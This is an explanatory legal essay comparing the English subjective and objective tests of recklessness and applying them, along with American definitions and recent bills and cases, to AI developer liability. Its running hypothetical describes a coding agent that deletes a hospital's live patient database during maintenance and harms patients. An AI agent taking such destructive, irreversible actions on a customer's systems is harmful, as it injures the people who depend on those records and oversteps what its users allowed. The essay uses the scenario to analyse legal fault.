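# Subjective and objective recklessness (Cunningham and Caldwell) as standards of liability for harm caused by AI systems

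## The two tests of recklessness and how they differ

Recklessness is a form of legal fault in which a person takes an unreasonable risk of causing harm, without necessarily meaning to cause it. It is less blameworthy than intention but more blameworthy than negligence, which is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, regardless of what one foresaw. English criminal law has used two tests of recklessness. Under the subjective test, called Cunningham recklessness after a 1957 case, a defendant is reckless only if he foresaw the risk and it was unreasonable to take it. Under the objective test, called Caldwell recklessness after a 1981 case, a defendant was also reckless if he created an obvious risk and gave it no thought. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, overruled Caldwell in 2003, and English courts now apply a restated version of the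 Cunningham test.

Both tests come from prosecutions of individuals for crimes such as poisoning, arson and reckless driving, and they apply only by analogy to companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The question for AI is whether a company should answer for serious harm its system causes only if its people saw the danger, or also if they never looked. Few writers on AI use the two English case names. Most discuss the question in terms of recklessness, negligence or duty of care, meaning the legal duty to take care not to injure others. The English cases are still useful because the judges had to decide, on small and concrete facts, what separates a person who saw a risk from one who ought to have seen it.

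For most serious crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both a harmful act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. Some offences and civil claims instead impose strict liability, meaning that a person is liable for the harm they cause even without proof of fault. The Cunningham and Caldwell tests differed on whether someone who had not thought of the risk could have a guilty state of mind.

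### Cunningham and the gas meter

The subjective test takes its name from the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham wrenched a gas meter off its pipes in the cellar of an empty house and stole it for the eight shillings inside. He did not turn off the stop tap, which was within two feet of the meter. Poisonous coal gas seeped through the cellar's loosely cemented rubble wall into the house next door, where it partly asphyxiated a neighbour, Sarah Wade, while she slept.

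Cunningham pleaded guilty to the theft but contested a second charge, under the Offences against the Person Act 1861, of "maliciously" causing Mrs Wade to take a noxious thing and so endangering her life. The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked. The appeal court disagreed and adopted a textbook definition under which malice requires either an actual intention to do the particular kind of harm that was done or recklessness about it. The accused is reckless if he "has foreseen that the particular kind of harm might be done" and has gone ahead regardless. Malice does not require ill will towards the victim. Stealing the gas meter was wicked, but the jury needed to decide whether Cunningham foresaw that removing it might injure someone. The court quashed the conviction because the jury had not been asked that question.

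The court did not find that Cunningham had missed the danger. In *The unresolved problem of recklessness* (1988), Williams, the leading academic defender of the subjective test, thought that a properly directed jury might still have convicted, because everyone knew that coal gas could kill. The jury might also have acquitted, because Cunningham may not have known the wall was porous, or may have supposed that the gas would rise. He never gave evidence, so all of this is speculation.

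Cunningham does not require a defendant to foresee the exact harm. The House of Lords' *R v Savage* (1991) dealt in part with Philip Parmenter, a father who had injured his baby son's legs and right forearm and who maintained that he had not realised his handling would hurt the child. Earlier judges had explained that in such a case the "particular kind of harm" meant some physical harm to some person, however minor. The defendant therefore had to foresee some harm, but not an injury as grave as the one that followed. Parmenter's trial judge told the jury it was enough that he "should have foreseen" some harm. The judge had borrowed the phrase from an older judgment, where it meant "did foresee". The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions that rested on that direction because jurors would naturally have taken it to mean "ought to have foreseen", which is an objective test. On the evidence,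 there was little doubt that Parmenter ought to have foreseen some harm.

The foreseen risk does not have to be large, either. Williams argued that prosecutors generally need to prove only that the defendant knew he was creating some small risk beyond those everyone faces in ordinary life, because imposing even a small known risk on other people is generally unjustified. If the conduct has some value, which smashing a gas meter does not, the risk has to be more substantial before taking it counts as reckless.

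### Caldwell and the hotel fire

Parliament passed the *Criminal Damage Act 1971* to replace a Victorian statute on malicious damage. Section 1 makes it an offence to destroy or damage another person's property without lawful excuse, either intentionally or "being reckless" as to whether that would happen. A more serious version, with a possible life sentence, applies where the offender intends to endanger life or is reckless about endangering it. The Act did not define "reckless", and through the 1970s the Court of Appeal read the word in the Cunningham sense, as requiring awareness of the risk.

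The House of Lords departed from this reading in *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis Appellant and Caldwell Respondent* (1981), known as Caldwell. The defendant had done some work for the proprietor of a residential hotel and bore him a grudge. One night he got very drunk, broke a window and set fire to a ground-floor room while about ten guests were in the building. Someone found the fire early and it did no serious damage. Caldwell admitted the lesser offence against property. He answered the charge of endangering life by saying he had been too drunk to think of the people inside.

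Lord Diplock, who gave the leading judgment, could have decided the appeal on intoxication alone, because the House of Lords had held five years earlier that self-induced intoxication is no defence to a crime for which recklessness is enough. Instead he laid down a general test of recklessness for the Act. Davies sets out its two limbs in *Recklessness Re-examined*. First, the defendant must have done an act that in fact created an obvious risk of destroying or damaging property. Second, when he did it, he must either not have "given any thought to the possibility of there being any such risk", or have recognised some risk and carried on. Lord Diplock took "reckless" to be an ordinary English word, which the dictionary defines as careless, regardless or heedless. He said that not troubling to think about a risk seemed to him as blameworthy a state of mind as recognising it and carrying on.

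Lords Keith and Roskill agreed with him, giving the new test a majority of three to two. Lords Wilberforce and Edmund-Davies would have kept the subjective meaning.

The second limb of the Caldwell direction includes the Cunningham test and adds the defendant who gave no thought to the risk. In *Recklessness*, Crosby (2008) reports the legal theorist Alan Norrie's observation that the two halves of this limb set different requirements for the risk. A defendant who gave no thought to the risk is reckless only if it was obvious, whereas one who recognised it and deliberately ran it is reckless, on Norrie's reading, even if it was small. J. C. Smith, another leading criminal lawyer, read the direction more literally and found an odd result. An expert who knowingly takes a risk that no ordinary person would have noticed is reckless under Cunningham, but might be acquitted under Caldwell because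 the risk was not "obvious".

Later the same day the House of Lords applied the test to driving, this time unanimously, in *Regina v Lawrence (Stephen)*, where a motorcyclist was charged with causing death by reckless driving. Lord Diplock now required an "obvious and serious" risk, meaning one that an ordinary prudent individual would not feel justified in treating as negligible. He told juries that they could infer from such a risk that the defendant was in one of the two guilty states of mind. But they had to consider any explanation he gave that might displace the inference, a qualification that later became important. Lord Hailsham said he agreed completely, but then described recklessness as a state of mind "going beyond mere inadvertence", which is hard to reconcile with a test under which a thoughtless person can be reckless. Davies calls the conflict regrettable and supposes that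 Lord Hailsham had not noticed it.

Williams's *Recklessness Redefined*, published within the year, called the two decisions, taken at face value, a "slap-happy repudiation" of a concept the courts had carefully developed. Later courts narrowed the test's scope. Seneviratne's *Carry on Caldwell* lists the crimes that the test did not cover, or no longer covered, by 2002: assault, rape, manslaughter, the offences of malice under the 1861 Act and, once Parliament had abolished reckless driving, driving offences. The test then applied mainly to criminal damage. Caldwell was therefore never the general English rule on recklessness, even during the twenty-two years when it was good law.

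### From Elliott to R v G

An "obvious" risk might mean one obvious to the defendant if he had stopped to think, or one obvious to an ordinary adult. Elliott v C (1983) adopted the second, harsher meaning. A fourteen-year-old girl of limited intelligence, who attended a remedial school, took shelter one night in a garden shed. To keep warm she poured white spirit on the floor and lit it, and the shed burned down. The magistrates acquitted her because they accepted that she had not known how flammable white spirit was and that the danger would not have been obvious to her however long she thought about it. On the prosecutor's appeal, a Divisional Court, a higher court that reviews magistrates' decisions, held that she was reckless because the only question was what a reasonable person would have seen. Robert Goff LJ reached this conclusion reluctantly and said that precedent constrained him.

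The reason for a defendant's thoughtlessness made no difference either. In R v Bell, a man drove his car into other vehicles in the streets of Bridlington, believing that the vehicles held evil spirits and that God was directing him. He said that he had given no thought to the risk. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for reckless driving because his account only confirmed that he had created an obvious and serious risk without thinking about it. In a later case, counsel argued that the reasonable person should be given the age and characteristics of the fifteen-year-old defendant, but the court rejected the argument.

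The Caldwell test ended with the case of two boys, G and R, aged eleven and twelve, who were camping out without their parents' permission. In the small hours they went into the yard behind a shop, lit some newspaper, threw it under a large plastic wheelie bin and left, thinking the paper would burn itself out on the concrete floor. The bin caught fire, and the fire spread to the shop and the adjoining buildings, causing about £1 million of damage. According to Seneviratne, the boys said it had never crossed their minds that the building might catch fire. Following Caldwell, the judge directed the jury to make no allowance for their youth. The jury convicted them, and the judge imposed a one-year supervision order. The Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal because only the House of Lords could depart from its decision in Caldwell.

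On 16 October 2003 the House of Lords overruled Caldwell in R v G. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports the holding that Lord Diplock had misread the Criminal Damage Act 1971, because Parliament had replaced "maliciously" with a more familiar word and had not meant to change the state of mind that the crime required. The judges also thought that a person who genuinely fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. They left an exception for people who miss the risk because they have made themselves drunk.

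The House of Lords then restated the test for criminal damage, which e-lawresources quotes in full in its note on *R v G & R*. A defendant is reckless about a circumstance only if he realises that it may exist, now or later, and about a result only if he realises that it may follow. In both cases it must also be, "in the circumstances known to him, unreasonable to take the risk". The test is therefore partly subjective, because it depends on what the defendant was aware of, and partly objective, because the court judges whether taking the risk was reasonable. The defendant's own opinion that the risk was worth taking does not excuse him.

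English courts have applied this approach well beyond criminal damage. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, English law treats people as reckless if they are aware of a risk and decide to take it, though for many offences taking the risk must also be unreasonable. The requirement of awareness still decides appeals. In *R v BCZ* (2025), the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal against conviction because of gaps in the trial judge's directions. According to an extract published by the barristers' chambers Red Lion Chambers, one gap was that the jury had never considered whether the defendant was aware of the risk of causing unnecessary suffering. The court refused to assume what the jury would have decided on that question.

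### The Caldwell gap

Lord Diplock's second limb covers a person who gave the risk no thought and a person who recognised it and went on, but not a person who considered the risk and wrongly decided that there was none. Academic lawyers noticed this omission almost at once and named it the lacuna, or Caldwell gap. Williams's standard illustration was R v Lamb (1967), in which a young man pointed a revolver at his friend as a joke, pulled the trigger and killed him. Lamb had considered the danger but wrongly ruled it out, because he had seen that neither of the two bullets lay opposite the barrel and did not know that pulling the trigger would turn the cylinder.

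Davies and J. C. Smith thought the gap was not an oversight. Lord Diplock had insisted that recklessness was a state of mind and had told juries to listen to the defendant's explanation. If a person who created an obvious risk was reckless whatever he thought, he would have nothing to explain. On this view, only the gap distinguishes Caldwell recklessness from negligence.

The gap is narrow in any case, because the defendant must have thought about the risk that led to the harm. Davies imagines a carrier who ships animals by sea and leaves them loose on deck. He has considered the danger that they will infect one another and has had them all vaccinated, but a wave washes them overboard. His care about disease is no defence, because he gave no thought to the obvious risk of leaving them loose. Similarly, a software company that tests its product thoroughly for one kind of failure but never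 considers another is thoughtless about the second.

The defendant must also have concluded that there was no risk, or at most a negligible one. The defendant in the Shimmen case did not meet this requirement. Shimmen, who held a green belt and a yellow belt in a Korean martial art, wanted to show his friends how well he could control a kick. He aimed at a plate-glass shop window, meaning to stop just short of it, and broke it. The magistrates acquitted him because he had considered the risk and believed he had dealt with it. The Divisional Court disagreed. Shimmen's own evidence was that he had eliminated "as much risk as possible" by aiming to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres, so he knew that some risk remained after his precautions. Engineers and safety specialists call this residual risk. Because he recognised it and kicked anyway, he was reckless under the part of Lord Diplock's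 test that repeats Cunningham.

So far the reasoning is sound, and Shimmen would probably be guilty under either test. Taylor J, who gave the judgment, also made the more doubtful suggestion that a person is reckless if he knew what risk his act would carry without adequate precautions, even if he believed that his own precautions had removed it. Davies objects that this makes the defendant answer for an abstract risk, the danger the act would have posed in someone else's hands. Williams complained that the court had "hovered" between eliminating a risk and minimising it without seeing the difference. If Taylor J were right, taking precautions would be evidence of guilt, and a careful person who made a mistake would be worse placed than one to whom no precaution had occurred. Diane Birch, whose comment Crosby records, thought that the decision had narrowed the gap to people confident that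 no precautions were needed. She found this morally odd, because someone who sees the need for precautions and is doing "his incompetent best" may be worthier than they are.

Lord Goff returned to this point in R v Reid (1992), a reckless driving case. He accepted that a driver who considers whether there is a risk and concludes that there is none might fall outside Lord Diplock's categories. But he expected this claim to help the driver only if he could point to a specific mistaken belief that, if true, would have ruled out the danger. A general feeling that all would be well was unlikely to be enough.

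Williams, who had once accepted the gap, came to doubt that it could survive, because almost everybody who acts without thinking of a danger vaguely believes that the act is safe. His example is a preoccupied driver who opens the car door and injures a passing cyclist. It is hard to say whether this driver failed to think about cyclists or assumed that there were none. If "I thought it was safe" were a defence, nearly every thoughtless defendant could use it. Williams called the position "unclear" and saw no good reason to draw the line. According to Crosby, no defendant ever argued the gap successfully. The House of Lords removed the need for it in criminal damage by overruling Caldwell, before any court had settled its limits.

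### Five developers and one hospital

A hypothetical accident can help compare the tests. Five companies each train an AI model and sell it as a coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computers. In AI policy, a developer is the company that trains a model, and a deployer is the company that puts it to use in a product or service. Here the developers sell directly to the customer, a hospital, so no separate deployer shares the blame. During routine maintenance, the agent deletes the hospital's live database of patient records, and patients come to harm. The five cases differ only in the developer's state of mind.

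Developer A's engineers had seen the agent run destructive commands in trials, and the company released it unchanged. Nobody at developer B raised the possibility that its agent might do this. Developer C tested carefully for this failure, with methods that any competent specialist would have approved, and wrongly concluded that it could not happen. Developer D also tested for it and concluded that there was no risk, but its tests were careless. It ran them on a practice system where the agent could read files but not delete them, and assumed that customers' systems would be set up the same way. An engineer at developer E warned the managers that the agent might delete live data. The managers suspected that this was true and decided not to test.

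The table assumes that releasing an agent with this risk was unreasonable. It also assumes that the risk was obvious to anyone who gave it competent thought, except in C's case, where competent testing had found nothing. It sets aside whether a particular statute would apply. For example, the Criminal Damage Act covers only tangible property, so the loss of the data would not by itself be an offence under it.

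| Developer | Cunningham | Caldwell | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: saw the risk and released | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| B: never considered it | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| C: tested carefully, wrongly found none | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| D: tested carelessly, found none | Not liable | Probably not liable (the gap) | Liable | Liable |
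| E: suspected it and chose not to test | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

B is the only case in which Cunningham and Caldwell clearly give different results. Its managers foresaw nothing, so they did not knowingly take a risk and were not reckless under Cunningham. But they also gave no thought to an obvious danger, which is the conduct Lord Diplock condemned in Caldwell. Explaining that a launch deadline had taken up everyone's attention would not help B, just as Bell's explanation did not help him.

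E meets the subjective test's requirement of awareness without knowing that the agent deletes data, because a person who suspects that something may happen is aware of a risk that it will. Lawyers call it wilful blindness when someone like E suspects a fact and deliberately does not check it. Many courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, which matters most for offences that require knowledge and not just awareness of a risk.

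C is not liable under Caldwell for two reasons. It considered the risk and ruled it out, and the risk was hardly obvious, since competent testing did not reveal it. D can rely only on the gap. Its position is better than Shimmen's, because it believed that the risk was absent and not merely reduced. It can also point, as Lord Goff would have required, to a particular mistaken fact, that customers' agents would have no power to delete files. Taylor J's remarks in Shimmen count against D, as does Williams's view that people who think and draw negligent conclusions should, in logic, fare no better under Caldwell than people who do not think. The authorities support no firmer conclusion than that D is probably not liable under Caldwell. D is plainly liable in negligence, since a reasonable developer would have tested the agent on a system like the customer's.

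The answers for C and D depend on how firmly each company reached its conclusion, and a real test report is more likely to describe a failure as rare than as impossible. Suppose C's report put the chance of a deletion at one in ten thousand sessions. C would then know of a residual risk, as Shimmen did, so it could no longer claim to have foreseen none, and both tests would treat it like A. Whether C was reckless would depend on whether the risk was reasonable to take. C would have a much stronger argument on that point than Shimmen, who kicked at a shop window, because a coding agent is useful and a one-in-ten-thousand risk may be worth taking with good backups in place.

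If A had found an obscure failure that only specialists could recognise, it would face the difficulty that J. C. Smith raised. Cunningham would still readily apply to A. On a literal reading of Caldwell, however, A might escape liability because the risk would not have been obvious to an ordinary prudent person. That would be a strange result, and Norrie's reading of the direction avoids it. Still, the difficulty is a reminder that Lord Diplock framed his test around fires and motorcycles, whose dangers everybody understands.

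In debates over AI liability, people often say that a company should answer for what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. This standard is objective, like Caldwell, but it is much closer to negligence. Under Caldwell the risk had to be obvious to an ordinary prudent individual, who knows little about software, whereas a reasonable developer would foresee a good deal that is not obvious to the public. The standard also lacks Caldwell's gap, so D would be liable under it despite testing and sincerely concluding that there was no risk, because a reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion. Caldwell as Lord Diplock worded it would hold B liable but not D. Anyone who wants both to be liable is asking for negligence, or perhaps for gross negligence, which is negligence bad enough to deserve punishment or to forfeit a legal protection. Williams thought that the difference between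 Caldwell and negligence had all but vanished by 1988, and it had if he was right about the gap.

### The American definitions

Many of the companies and lawsuits are American, and American law defines recklessness differently. For crimes, the usual reference is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, and the disregard must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. The Code's causation rules, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Causation*, make the same distinction. They limit a reckless person's responsibility by reference to the risk of which he "is aware", and a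 negligent person's by reference to the risk of which he "should be aware".

The Model Penal Code's test of conscious disregard adds two requirements to Cunningham that English law generally does not impose. The risk must be substantial, and disregarding it must be a gross departure from acceptable conduct. Williams disagreed with the first requirement on principle and doubted the need for the second. Under the Code, B, C and D are not reckless, while A and E are reckless if the chance of deletion was substantial. That could be hard to prove for E, because its managers suspected the risk but refused to test for it, and so had no measurement.

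Civil claims for injury use different definitions of recklessness. The American Law Institute also publishes the Restatements of Torts, summaries of judge-made law that courts often adopt but are not bound by. Under section 500 of the second Restatement (1965), a person can be reckless if he knows, or has reason to know, facts that would lead a reasonable person to realise that his conduct creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm, and the risk is substantially greater than negligence requires. Under section 2 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, the person must know of the risk, or know facts that make it obvious to anyone in his situation. The precaution he failed to take must also have been so small a burden, relative to the size of the risk, that his failure shows indifference. Most states allow punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation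 to punish the defendant, only for conduct that is at least reckless, so the definition can affect how much a defendant pays.

American civil recklessness therefore lies between the two English tests. The defendant must know the underlying facts, which is more than Lord Diplock required, but need not have inferred the risk from them, as Cunningham requires. If B's engineers knew that the agent could run deletion commands on a live system without asking anyone, and that a confirmation prompt would have taken an afternoon to add, a jury could find B reckless although nobody there had thought about a hospital losing its records. D could not rely on the gap in Lord Diplock's test, because the American wording makes no exception for people who know the facts and reach the wrong conclusion. It would have to argue either that it did not know how customers' systems were set up, which is the crucial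 fact, or that a company that tested at all, however badly, was not indifferent.

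## Where the choice of test decides an AI case

Most people injured by an AI system will never need to prove that its developer was reckless, because they will sue for compensation, which ordinarily requires only negligence or, for some defective products, no fault at all. The patients in the hospital example can win a negligence claim against developer B even if no one at B ever thought about deleted records. The difference between Cunningham and Caldwell matters only where the law requires something worse than negligence, mainly in prosecutions, in claims for punitive damages, and under statutes that shield a company from liability unless it was reckless.

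### Ordinary claims for compensation

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not legally binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explained in *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), but the High Court has relied on an earlier one about cryptoassets. The AI statement covers only non-deliberate harm under private law, so it does not deal with crime.

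The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses. The hospital bought its agent directly from the developer, so its claim would depend first on the warranties and exclusions in that contract. The patients have no contract with the developer and would normally sue in negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. According to *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's detailed summary of the statement, the standard is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have done. Courts will probably decide this using industry guidance, expert evidence and testing, none of which depends on what B's managers had in mind.

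Whether a company owes a duty can also depend on what it ought to have known. The taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The taskforce thinks the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products, is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because the model has so many possible uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, draws the same contrast between narrow applications and foundation models. Developers A to E train their own models, but they sell a finished coding agent for a known purpose, which puts them closer to the maker of the radiology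 tool.

A company's actual knowledge still matters in two kinds of English civil claim. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it releases a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. If a criminal had told the agent to wipe the hospital's records, A might be liable on this basis, but B would not. The taskforce expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences.

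The other claim is deceit, the civil wrong of fraud, which requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly. Since Derry v Peek (1889), a person has been reckless in this sense only if he did not care whether the statement was true, and an honest belief is a defence even if he formed it carelessly. Suppose D and E each assure the hospital that the agent cannot delete live data. D believes this because of its poor tests, so it has not committed deceit. E's managers suspect that the assurance is false and give it anyway, so they probably have.

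In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally imposes strict liability for AI only when it forms part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car, and not when a company supplies it purely as software or as a service. Unless Parliament changes this, C would probably owe the patients nothing, since it tested carefully and was not negligent. The hospital might still have to pay them. In an example from the taskforce's statement, a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

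American claims for compensation also rest mainly on negligence and product liability. Some legislators have proposed duty-of-care bills that would write a reasonable-developer standard into statute. A recklessness shield would instead take away negligence claims that people can already bring.

### A shield against liability in Illinois

On 4 February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 3444 in Illinois. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. OpenAI had until then mostly resisted restrictive bills, and *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (PPC Land, 2026) describes its support for this one as a notable change of approach.

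The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applied to developers of frontier models, which it defined as models whose training takes more than 10^26 computational operations or costs more than $100 million in computing. The shield covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to come through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

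These thresholds would have had a perverse effect, because the bill left the law on smaller accidents as it was. A developer would have owed ordinary care to the victims of a moderate accident, but only a duty not to be reckless to the victims of a catastrophe. Suppose D's agent deletes a whole hospital network's records, and a human who did the same would be guilty of a computer crime. If 40 patients are seriously injured, they can sue D for negligence and should win. If 140 are, D can claim the shield, and all 140 might recover nothing.

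To qualify, the developer must not have "intentionally or recklessly" caused the harm, and it must have published two documents on its website. The first, a safety and security protocol that the developer must also have followed before release, would summarise how it tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms, what thresholds it uses to identify a critical risk, what safeguards it applies, whether outsiders check its work, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The second, a transparency report published when the developer released the model, would summarise the results of its assessments and the steps it took to address any risks. The developer could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both. It could also satisfy these requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access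 to its models for evaluation.

These alternatives were loosely drafted. A developer that used one was "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contained both the duty to publish and the rule against reckless harm. Read literally, the provision might have protected even a reckless company that had signed up to the European rules. The bill's official synopsis suggests that the alternatives replaced only the publication requirements, and a court would probably have preferred that narrower reading.

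The bill also excused a developer from publishing the two documents if it "does not reasonably foresee" any material difference in capabilities or risks of critical harm between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This phrase combines the subjective and objective tests. "Foresee" concerns the developer's own expectations, while "reasonably" suggests that a court could reject an expectation that no sensible developer would have held. A developer that has not yet evaluated its new model has little evidence of a difference, so the exemption could have rewarded companies for assuming that each model resembled the last. The exemption covered only publication, so recklessness would still have been at issue, and the bill did not settle whether the developer had to disprove it or the victims had to prove it.

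The bill did not define "recklessly" either, and the word has two quite different meanings in Illinois law. The Illinois Criminal Code's definition is almost the same as the Model Penal Code's and requires conscious disregard of the risk. If the court adopts that definition, Developer B keeps the shield because nobody at B was conscious of the risk. The patients' families could not recover anything from B once it had published its documents, no matter how obvious the danger was or how many patients died.

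In civil cases, Illinois courts more often ask whether conduct was "wilful and wanton", a category that includes reckless disregard for the safety of others. In Schneiderman v Interstate Transit Lines (1946), the Illinois Supreme Court gave two examples of such disregard, which were failing to take ordinary care to prevent a known impending danger and a "failure to discover the danger through recklessness or carelessness" when ordinary care would have revealed it. Later Illinois decisions have repeated this wording. The second example closely describes B, since anyone there who had given the matter competent thought would have seen that the agent might delete live data, so B would probably lose the shield.

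The civil definition is harsher than Caldwell in one respect, because it has no equivalent of the Caldwell gap. D falls within that gap because it looked for the danger but carelessly failed to find it. Under the civil definition, it too could lose the shield. The table assumes that the harm was large enough to count as critical harm, that the developer published both documents, and that the risk was unreasonable.

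| Developer | Criminal Code definition | Wilful and wanton definition |
|---|---|---|
| A: saw the risk and released | Loses the shield | Loses the shield |
| B: never considered it | Keeps the shield | Probably loses it |
| C: tested carefully, wrongly found none | Keeps the shield | Keeps the shield |
| D: tested carelessly, found none | Keeps the shield | Probably loses it |
| E: suspected it and chose not to test | Loses it if the risk was substantial | Loses the shield |

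There are good arguments for each definition. The bill's description of critical harm supports the criminal one, because it refers to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or negligence". The drafters evidently had criminal terms in mind and distinguished recklessness from negligence, and courts usually give a word the same meaning throughout a statute. If "recklessly" included every careless failure to discover a danger, the shield would also protect hardly anyone from a negligence claim. It would still protect C from strict liability, but that is little protection from a bill whose main purpose was to limit liability.

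On the other side, the bill concerned civil damages, so the civil cases are the natural guide, and courts tend to give a narrow reading to statutes that take away existing rights to sue. Illinois judges have also treated wilful and wanton conduct as a sliding scale. In Ziarko v Soo Line Railroad (1994), the state supreme court said that such conduct may range from only slightly worse than negligence to only slightly less serious than intentional wrongdoing. Illinois's standard jury instruction on wilful and wanton conduct requires "utter indifference to or conscious disregard for" the safety of others. A court could adopt this as a middle position. D's tests, though poor, might then protect it from liability, because a company that tests at all is not utterly indifferent. B, which ran no tests, could not make that argument. Given the bill's wording, a court seems somewhat more likely to have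 chosen the criminal definition, but families suing B would have had a respectable argument against it.

The publication requirements could also have affected whether a developer was found reckless. A transparency report had to summarise the risks the developer had identified, and a developer that reports a risk can hardly deny having foreseen it. At the April hearing on the bill, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, testified that at least three leading companies had already disclosed in their own safety evaluations that their models may give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons. If one of those models contributed to an attack, the company could not have claimed to be unaware of the risk and would have had to argue that releasing the model was reasonable despite it.

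Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a markedly weak approach to catastrophes and unlikely to pass. By May, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for the central provision. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Transformer, reproduced in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. On 22 May the senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027 unless members revive it. Illinois instead enacted a law that requires large developers to have independent auditors check their safety compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway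 and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would have offered narrower protection but has not become law. It concerned AI tools that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in their work for clients. The developer of a tool would have been immune from civil claims over the tool's errors if it published documents describing the model's evaluation and intended behaviour, told the professionals about known failures, and kept this information up to date. The immunity did not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. Unlike the Illinois bill, the RISE Act set no minimum number of casualties, so it would have applied to a single patient's misdiagnosis. But it would probably not have covered the coding agent, because the hospital's technicians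 are not licensed professionals advising a client.

The RISE Act did not define recklessness either, but federal courts would have had clearer guidance than Illinois courts. In Safeco v Burr (2007), a dispute about credit reports, the US Supreme Court noted that civil law has generally judged recklessness objectively. The risk must be unjustifiably high and "either known or so obvious that it should be known". A developer that overlooked an obvious failure in its medical tool could therefore have lost the immunity, just as B would have been reckless under Caldwell.

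### Punitive damages and Benavides v Tesla

English courts rarely award punitive damages, but in the United States they can be several times the compensation. The most prominent punitive award involving an automated system so far followed a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

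In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury awarded $59 million for the loss of Benavides and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

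Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Its statute defines gross negligence as conduct "so reckless or wanting in care" that it amounted to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's life, safety or rights. If "conscious" applies to both "disregard" and "indifference", the company must have been aware of the danger. If it applies only to "disregard", a company that never considered an obvious danger might also be grossly negligent, and B would be at risk of punitive damages.

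The verdict does not show which of these the jury had in mind. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, says in a brief supporting Tesla that the plaintiffs went to trial only on strict liability and that the jury made no specific findings about how blameworthy Tesla was. Because the jurors awarded punitive damages, they must have accepted that Tesla's conduct met Florida's definition, and to that extent they found it reckless. But they may have thought that Tesla knew drivers would rely too heavily on Autopilot, or only that it did not care enough to find out.

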